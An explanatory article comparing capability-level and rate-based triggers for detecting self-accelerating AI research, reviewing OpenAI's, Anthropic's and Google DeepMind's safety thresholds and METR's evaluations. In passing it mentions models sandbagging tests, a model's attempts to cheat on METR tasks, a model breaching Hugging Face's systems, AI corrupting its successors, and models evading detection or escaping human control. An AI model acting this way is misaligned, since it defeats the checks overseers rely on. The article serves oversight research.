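# Level-based and rate-based triggers for detecting self-accelerating AI progress

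## What level triggers and rate triggers measure

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems to do much of the research behind the next ones. Some researchers worry that AI progress could speed itself up and move too fast for people to supervise, and they have proposed a pause, or at least a review, if this begins. Such a proposal needs a trigger, which is a condition stated in advance that calls for a set response once it is met, such as a pause, a review or stronger safeguards. A level trigger fires when an AI system reaches a stated capability, such as carrying out certain research tasks on its own. A rate trigger fires when observers find that AI progress has exceeded a stated multiple of an earlier pace, such as double.

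### How AI could speed up its own improvement

The idea of self-accelerating AI progress goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, break the modern version into two steps. First, AI systems that get better and faster at research and development (R&D) enlarge the effective research workforce. Second, this workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. The first step is under way. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that in August 2026 its systems did 26% of its R&D work on their own under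 broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. It is less clear how strong the second step will be, because good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more.

Chan and colleagues give three reasons for concern. First, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than defences. AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people still have to manufacture and administer the vaccines. Second, as people do less of the research, they could lose the chance and skill to catch faults, including a system that corrupts its own successors. Third, a company or state that suddenly gains a large lead could escape the checks that normally constrain it. Chan and colleagues also note that delay has downsides, such as later medical cures, and warn that a government could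 abuse the power to slow research.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes limits on monthly capability gains and enforced pauses at certain capability levels among the restrictions that the danger of an intelligence explosion might justify. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposes using both kinds of rule together. In a September 2023 talk to Anthropic's staff, published as *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, he also urged companies both to track the pace of progress and to test whether AI could do difficult research tasks alone.

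### Level, rate and change of rate

To see how the two triggers differ, suppose a laboratory scores its best system every six months. The score starts at 100 and climbs by 15 points a year until month 24, when the pace doubles to 30 points a year. The level on any date is the score itself, and the rate is the number of points gained per year. The change of rate is zero except at month 24, when the rate jumps by 15 points a year. The slope ratio is the rate after a chosen date divided by the rate before it, and at month 24 it is 2.

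Suppose the laboratory has a level trigger that fires at a score of 140 and a rate trigger that fires when the gain over the past twelve months reaches 30 points, twice the old yearly gain.

| Month | Score | Gain over past 12 months | Level trigger (140) | Rate trigger (twice the old pace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 115 | 15 | not fired | not fired |
| 18 | 122.5 | 15 | not fired | not fired |
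| 24 | 130 | 15 | not fired | not fired |
| 30 | 145 | 22.5 | fires | not fired |
| 36 | 160 | 30 | already fired | fires |
| 42 | 175 | 30 | already fired | already fired |

At month 30 the score is 7.5 points higher than it would have been at the old pace, and the level trigger fires. The rate trigger does not fire yet, because half of its twelve-month window falls before the change. It fires at month 36, when the system has gained 30 points since the change, which would have taken two years at the old pace.

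The level trigger fired first, but the acceleration had little effect on when it fired. If the score had kept rising at 15 points a year, it would have reached 145 at month 36, and the level trigger would have fired only one reading later than it did. The laboratory learns from this trigger how capable the system is, but not how soon the next system will come. If the laboratory had set the level at 170, the rate trigger would have fired first, at month 36, and the level trigger would have fired at month 42.

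### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general capability, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compiles from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI systems). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If two benchmarks both have a difficulty of about 145, a rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on the one with the shallower slope and from 25% to 72% on the one with the steeper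 slope. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. An ECI score or its rate of increase over time therefore means nothing alone, but a change in that rate does indicate faster or slower progress. Epoch fits all the scores together, so a model's ECI may shift slightly when new results come in. Epoch hoped from the start that the index would reveal changes in the pace of progress, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

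METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do unaided, developed the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes,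 with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and it considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any one model's value. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Most capability measures are logarithmic, so equal steps on the scale stand for equal multiplications of an underlying quantity. Each extra ECI point multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. Time horizons double at roughly regular intervals, so they follow a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis. A straight line on such a chart is already exponential growth. In the debate over triggers, "acceleration" means that the line bends upward, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. World population accelerated in this sense for most of two thousand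 years. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives 1,100 years for the doubling from 200 million to 400 million, and 40 years for the doubling from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

The invented series looks more dramatic when converted to time horizons. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, a gain of 15 points a year means three doublings, or eightfold growth in the horizon, and 30 points a year means six doublings, or 64-fold growth.

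A level trigger needs only a scale that puts systems in the right order. A rate trigger also needs a point to mean as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom, since otherwise a bend in the trend may come from the scale rather than from a change in the pace of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the intervals, so the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100.

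### Kinds of acceleration

A bend in the trend can have causes other than AI, such as a company buying far more chips or hiring far more researchers. Proposals for triggers therefore often concentrate on software progress, which is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and methods at a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson measures it by the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. If that requirement used to halve every twelve months and now halves every four, software progress has tripled in speed, and the requirement now falls eightfold in a year instead of twofold. Software also has the shortest feedback loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes it from the loops in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them, which take longer because they depend on factories.

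The labour speedup is how many times faster research staff work with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress is overall because of AI's contribution. A large labour speedup may produce only a small progress multiplier, because staff who write code three times faster may still have to wait for the same experiments to run on the same chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term self-sustaining acceleration for cases where AI systems alone can keep progress speeding up, without any growth in human labour or computing power. Fast progress may not meet that test, because speed may jump once when AI first takes over the research and then hold steady or fall back, much as the invented series jumps at month 24 and then runs straight. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big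 would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the initial jump and the later acceleration separately. They expect the jump to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and give only about a 60% chance that progress then keeps accelerating. Both estimates rest on judgements fed into a model, since nobody has yet observed full automation.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the term to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This excludes some extremely fast growth, since Ord shows that a quantity can outgrow every exponential and still be finite on every date. Davidson and colleagues count a large enough initial jump as an explosion even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. Chan and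 colleagues' definition suits a trigger best because people can compare a month's progress with a year's but can't observe capabilities reaching infinity, though Chan and colleagues concede that it is hard to say precisely when an explosion has begun.

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues dispute this, since ideas may become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, or some scarce input may limit the feedback loop. Researchers usually summarize the balance between these forces with the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

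### Delays and errors

Detection delay is the time between the start of an acceleration and a trigger firing. A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires but no self-accelerating progress is under way. A missed alarm occurs when self-accelerating progress sets off no trigger, or sets one off too late for the response to matter. Shortening the delay tends to produce more false alarms.

Suppose each score in the laboratory example could be off by up to 4 points in either direction. Before month 24 the true twelve-month gain is 15 points, so the measured gain could be anywhere from 7 to 23. A trigger set at twice the old pace requires a gain of 30 points, so measurement error alone cannot set it off, but it fires a year late. Comparing scores six months apart would halve the delay, because the trigger would then require a gain of 15 points, which arrives at month 30. But the true six-month gain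 at the old pace is 7.5 points, and error could raise the measured gain to 15.5, so the trigger could fire when progress has not sped up. Keeping the twelve-month comparison but lowering the multiple to one and a half would also cut the delay to six months. It would also allow false alarms, because the trigger would require only 22.5 points and the measured gain could reach 23.

Davidson guards against a "fluke" by requiring a long stretch of fast progress. His rate trigger fires when a company makes three years' worth of software progress at the 2020–23 pace in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. He would accept one year's worth in six months if AI is very likely the cause. Neither version helps if progress goes from slightly faster to three times faster almost at once, so he adds a test of whether AI can do many research tasks by itself.

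That test is a level trigger, and it also reduces one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Davidson wants it set so that an AI that fails is very unlikely to be able to triple the speed of software progress. This keeps missed alarms rare, but some systems will pass without speeding up progress much. When a company suspects this has happened, he would have the company pause anyway, give the system to a small number of staff, and measure how it affects their work.

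## The triggers in AI companies' safety policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and commits the company to a response when a model crosses one. All three have set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and between them they use both level and rate conditions. The companies wrote these thresholds themselves and can revise them. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026.

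### OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines self-improvement as a system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Each kind has a High threshold, for models that significantly worsen an existing threat, and a Critical threshold, for models that pose an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI counts only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

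A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant," compared with how they worked in 2024. The response specific to this threshold is tighter security around the model, such as strict limits on access and regular outside audits. For High models in biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI adds safeguards against misuse by customers. It treats High self-improvement as an early milestone by which its safety research and security need to be well advanced, because the Critical threshold may follow.

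A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can recursively self-improve, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, is a level condition, although OpenAI gives no test for "superhuman." The lagging indicator is a rate condition. The model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

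Once either indicator is met, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A separate rule requires it to have sufficient safeguards while it continues to develop the model.

Before 2025 OpenAI tracked self-improvement as part of a category called model autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to copy itself and to act alone for long periods. It made self-improvement a separate category because it poses a distinct risk, a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in capabilities, and needs different tests. Describing the acceleration as hard to track is in tension with OpenAI's own rule that it must be able to measure a capability before tracking it at this level.

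OpenAI does not use test scores alone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It runs automated tests with preset pass marks on models before release, and may follow them with slower studies by outside experts. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and recommends a response. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group, though the board of directors can reverse the decision. The models o3 and o4-mini were the first to go through this process, and OpenAI reported at their launch that the group had found that neither reached High in any category.

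OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical capability system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

### OpenAI's policy since the Hugging Face incident

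In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, another model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On August 18 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

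OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds of April 2025 still seem to apply, since the company does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, OpenAI used its existing thresholds to designate Astra as its first Critical model, in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has not reached Critical for self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026) quotes a September post in which OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today."

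The Astra case gives some idea of what a halt over self-improvement would look like, because OpenAI's policy prescribes almost the same response, word for word, to Critical models in cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also suspended many Astra workloads until they met a new security standard, but continued those that already did. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face breach and the possible Critical rating as reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of the response was due to the threshold alone. If a self-improvement trigger produced a similar response, OpenAI would suspend the work that fell short of its new standard and continue the rest.

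OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Internal users include employees who build AI, so a check on self-improvement has to come before internal deployment if it is to happen before the model helps build its successors.

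### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In a post about a later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) describes the original as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a stated capability. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. The first policy also had a level condition for autonomy, a benchmark of whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

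Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, after reviewing the first year, according to its public version history (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. The longer interval also gives models more time to pass a threshold between tests. The first policy had called for a sixfold "scaling buffer," a safety margin for models that grow between tests, but Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

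In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research thresholds in two to clarify which capabilities would need safeguards beyond ASL-3, and gave more detail on the safeguards for each. The first threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The second was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling, meaning growth in the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. This made the level-based and rate-based conditions separate triggers. If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explained how the company had reduced them.

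In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like." It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It explained that preset capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but its tests could not settle whether they had passed them. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models were available by the time such studies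 finished. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic also doubted that it could carry out the later safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritising competitiveness and growth. Anthropic thought that defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily would go against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry. It now publishes safety goals that it describes as nonbinding, and Risk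 Reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review some of these reports.

The same rewrite loosened Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's clause on other developers' releases also makes the response depend on competitors, but it applies only after another company has released a dangerous system, and OpenAI must still keep its safeguards stricter than that company's.

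In version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can pause whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Later that year, it delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of new advanced models by six weeks. The company told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

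Version 3.1 also clarified the threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 had described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic confirmed that it meant overall progress, so a labour speedup of 2 is not enough and the progress multiplier must reach 2. For example, if a twelve-month research project consists of six months of staff work and six months of waiting for training runs, doubling the staff's speed shortens it to nine months, which makes progress only a third faster. Progress would double only if the staff's work took no time.

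Anthropic did not change this threshold in the next two updates. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it mainly revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

### Comparing the conditions

The table sets out the conditions at OpenAI and at Anthropic, including Anthropic's conditions from 2025 so that the change is visible.

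| Company and threshold | Kind | Condition | Baseline | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Level | Impact equal to a strong mid-career engineer assistant for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Tighter security | OpenAI's leadership, with the board able to reverse it |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | Level | Superhuman research-scientist agent | Human research scientists | Halt until OpenAI specifies Critical-standard safeguards | As above |
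| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Rate | A generation of progress in one fifth of the time, for several months | Pace in 2024 | As for the leading indicator | As above |
| Anthropic, 2025 (AI R&D-4) | Level | Full automation of entry-level AI research work | Entry-level researchers | Affirmative case on misalignment risks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 2025 (acceleration) | Rate | Dramatic acceleration in effective scaling | Earlier rate of effective scaling | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic |
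| Anthropic, 2026 | Rate | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall capabilities | Pace in 2018–2024 | Risk Reports, with no pause pledged if Anthropic lacks a significant lead | Anthropic |

Both companies compare today's pace with the pace in a fixed past period. If they used the previous year's pace instead, a gradual acceleration would keep raising the baseline and might never activate the trigger.

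OpenAI's threshold of five times the 2024 pace is more than 2.5 times Anthropic's threshold of twice the 2018–2024 average if progress was faster in 2024 than in the years before. Suppose a capability score rose by an average of 15 points a year over 2018–2024, but by 20 points in 2024. Anthropic's condition would then require 30 points a year, or one and a half times the 2024 pace, while OpenAI's would require 100 points a year, sustained for several months. A forum essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that a trigger this high fires too late.

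OpenAI has committed to halt development if its condition is met, whereas Anthropic has set a lower threshold and promised a weaker response once a model crosses it.

### Other frameworks and proposals

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for AI that accelerates machine-learning research and another for AI that automates it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the framework's third version, which covers more kinds of risk. An automation threshold is level-based. An acceleration threshold could be level-based or rate-based, depending on whether a company assesses how much a model could speed up research or waits until research has actually sped up.

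Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. For loss of control, which includes risks from self-improvement, the framework uses three tiers, all of them level conditions that do not refer to the pace of progress. A Tier 1 model can complete complex, multi-step tasks, but not as well as an expert. A Tier 2 model has about the same impact as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods, and can hide its behaviour so well that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI does not release a model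 if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

OpenAI has also proposed level conditions for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. It would define these thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, but it gives no figures. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Recent models owe much of their ability to such techniques, so a model could become far better at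 research without a corresponding improvement in perplexity.

### What companies can check before a model is in use

A company can test a level condition before its staff start using a model. It can give the model research tasks, compare the results with those of human researchers, and delay internal use if the model meets the condition. OpenAI's superhuman agent condition, Anthropic's former threshold for entry-level automation, and the loss-of-control tiers can all be tested this way.

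Such tests are better at ruling a capability out than at confirming it. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a model that passes them has not necessarily crossed it. Even a low score isn't conclusive, because better tools and prompts may later draw more out of the same model, so OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's response is to find a way of testing that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. Both companies have treated models as over a threshold when they could not rule it out, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer missed crossings.

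Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests every frontier model that it plans to release. Among systems meant only for internal use, it tests agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability. It can also test a model partway through training if it forecasts a severe risk before release. A model that helps researchers but is not such an agent could therefore begin to speed up AI research before any test.

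OpenAI's High threshold falls between the two kinds of check. A company can estimate beforehand whether a model performs like a good mid-career engineer, but OpenAI defines the threshold by the model's impact on its researchers, which it can measure only once they are working with the model.

Rate conditions are the last to be met. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a model to have already caused several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. If model generations were four weeks apart, three new ones could arrive in three months, before the condition was met. Anthropic's condition also depends on past progress if the company judges it by results.

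A company can avoid this delay by acting on a forecast. OpenAI extends its extra safeguards during development to models it forecasts will reach Critical, and it starts preparing safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. Anthropic's 2025 wording, the "ability to cause" an acceleration, also allowed this approach. But OpenAI's framework contains no forecasting method, so the Safety Advisory Group would have to judge for itself how much a model is about to speed up research.

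## The case for triggering on a capability level

The main argument for a level trigger is that it can fire before staff use a model to build the next one. A test at public release would come too late, because companies often use new models for AI R&D before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

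A level trigger also requires testing only one model. An outside evaluator without earlier models' scores can still check whether a new model can carry out a given research task.

The strongest argument is that acceleration could be sudden. In his 2023 talk, Davidson said he expected AI to speed up progress gradually, but he also thought a new model might manage a wide range of research tasks that its predecessor could not, and take a company from very little acceleration to a dangerous amount in one step. Suppose a model tripled the pace of software progress on the day staff received it. Davidson's rate trigger, which requires three years' worth of progress in 18 months, would fire nine months later, after nine months at the old pace and nine at triple the pace. By then the company would have made 27 months' worth of progress with the new model. A level trigger could have fired before anyone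 used the model.

### Davidson's task-based warning sign

Davidson designed his second warning sign, the test of research tasks, for this case. In his 2025 note, he sets the danger threshold at AI that could make software progress three times faster than in 2020–23, which he thinks would probably require automating more than 75% of AI research tasks. The warning sign is a model that can do enough of these tasks alone that it might soon reach that threshold. He recommends that a company seeing this sign pause unless it already has strong protections, including security that can stop a state from stealing the model and outside oversight of major decisions.

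Davidson suggests, for example, giving a model ten research tasks to do on its own. The company could argue that a model unable to do five of them will not speed up progress much, though it might still speed it up by 50%. The test only has to make a tripling of the pace of progress very implausible for any model that fails, so it does not need to measure the speedup.

A capability-level trigger is meant to rule out danger, much like a sensitive medical screening test. A negative result lets the doctor dismiss the disease, while a positive result only leads to more tests. The argument depends on identifying something that a dangerous model must be able to do. If AI does a share s of research work instantly, research can run at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast as before, so AI would have to take over more than two-thirds of the work to triple the pace. A model that cannot do half of a set of basic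 tasks is probably well short of that.

### The cost of firing early

Davidson would start with basic tasks, because failure at basic tasks is strong evidence that a model is safe in this respect. But models will pass such a test long before they transform research, so he wants companies to design a harder test when a model comes close to passing, and to hold the new test to the same standard. If a model passes the test meant to trigger a pause, and the company goes ahead after a trial with a few staff, he would have the company review that decision every month for six months and set a new test that would trigger another pause.

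This only works if the harder test is ready in time. Anthropic did not have one ready when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its models had already reached the ceiling of most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, which could mean 1% or 49%. Five employees initially gave other answers. After Anthropic contacted them, four settled on the lowest answer, and one never answered the question directly.

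METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own evaluations and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A company deciding whether to give a new model to its staff would not yet have evidence from public use.

### A rule-out argument in practice

METR made a more detailed rule-out argument when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR asked whether OpenAI's models could make researchers more than ten times faster within six months. It measured the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, then projected growth from OpenAI's past models, allowing for measurement error and for similar models that OpenAI might already have been using internally. The top of the projected range was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that most reasonable projections would stay below 20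 hours and treated 20 hours as the upper bound.

METR argued that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would be unlikely to make researchers ten times faster. Engineers have to review, correct and understand code that AI writes, and in some areas this probably takes more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write it themselves. It also expects models to do worse at real work than on its tasks. Earlier agents could solve programming problems that take a person an hour, but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

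The argument is persuasive for a tenfold speedup, but it would not rule out Davidson's tripling. If review takes a fifth of the original time, engineers can still work up to five times faster, which could triple software progress at a company where staff rarely wait for experiments. METR also warned that it could not rule out a break in the trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough. Because its conclusion covers future models that METR has not tested, it loses the level trigger's advantage against sudden jumps, which depends on testing each new model.

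### A halt at a two-month time horizon

The forum essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that OpenAI halt when a model reaches a 50% time horizon of two months. Such a model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, which is roughly how long a good researcher working without AI needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. The essay rejects OpenAI's own level condition, the superhuman research-scientist agent, partly because a model that outperforms the best researchers leaves too little time to act.

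The essay proposes that an independent body decide whether a model has reached the trigger level. It points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement. METR (2026) has since evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and concluded that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement, although OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication.

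The essay concedes that two months is "somewhat arbitrary" and may be too permissive, but defends committing to a concrete number in advance. A commenter adds the political argument that people may accept a red line in the future more readily than a pause today.

The proposal sets the stopping point at two months because that is the length of a research project, and no theory predicts that progress starts to sustain itself there. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, while METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extends only to 20. The horizon would have to double about four times to go from 20 hours to 350, and neither METR's argument nor the proposal shows that models in this range are safe. A model below the two-month line could still be dangerous, because much of a research project consists of tasks that take hours or days, and the model could take over most of the engineering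 well before it reaches the line.

Even a concrete number can be disputed. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It trusted neither figure and relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

### Getting the most out of a model

A rule-out argument assumes that the testers have drawn out nearly everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. Davidson says that the model should have the best available tools and scaffolding, meaning the software around a model that lets it plan and act over many steps. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the measured horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

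METR checked several other ways it might have underestimated the model. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Both increases were small compared with a 20-hour bound. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically and had not suppressed the model's abilities. METR did not independently verify these assurances.

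A model can also improve after it fails the test. Davidson said in his talk that a better prompt, further training or a new scaffold can often help a model in a particular field as much as five times the training compute would, and sometimes as much as twenty times. A company would therefore have to repeat the test when its tools improve, or set the pass mark low enough to allow for later gains.

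Chance also affects whether a model passes. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of ten tasks and must succeed in at least half its attempts to pass. It would fail about 17% of the time with one attempt per task, and about 6% of the time with five.

### Whether the tasks stand for research

AI research includes choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, with less coverage of generating and prioritising ideas. They cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which of two research ideas will perform better. A model that was good at this but weak at programming could fail a test of engineering tasks and still speed up progress by helping a company avoid experiments that would fail.

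A more serious problem is that AI can speed up research without working alone. A forum essay, *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, argues that laboratories can speed up in easier ways than automating the whole process, so tests of autonomous research are a poor guide to their speed. When Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, METR similarly replied that progress could accelerate massively if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

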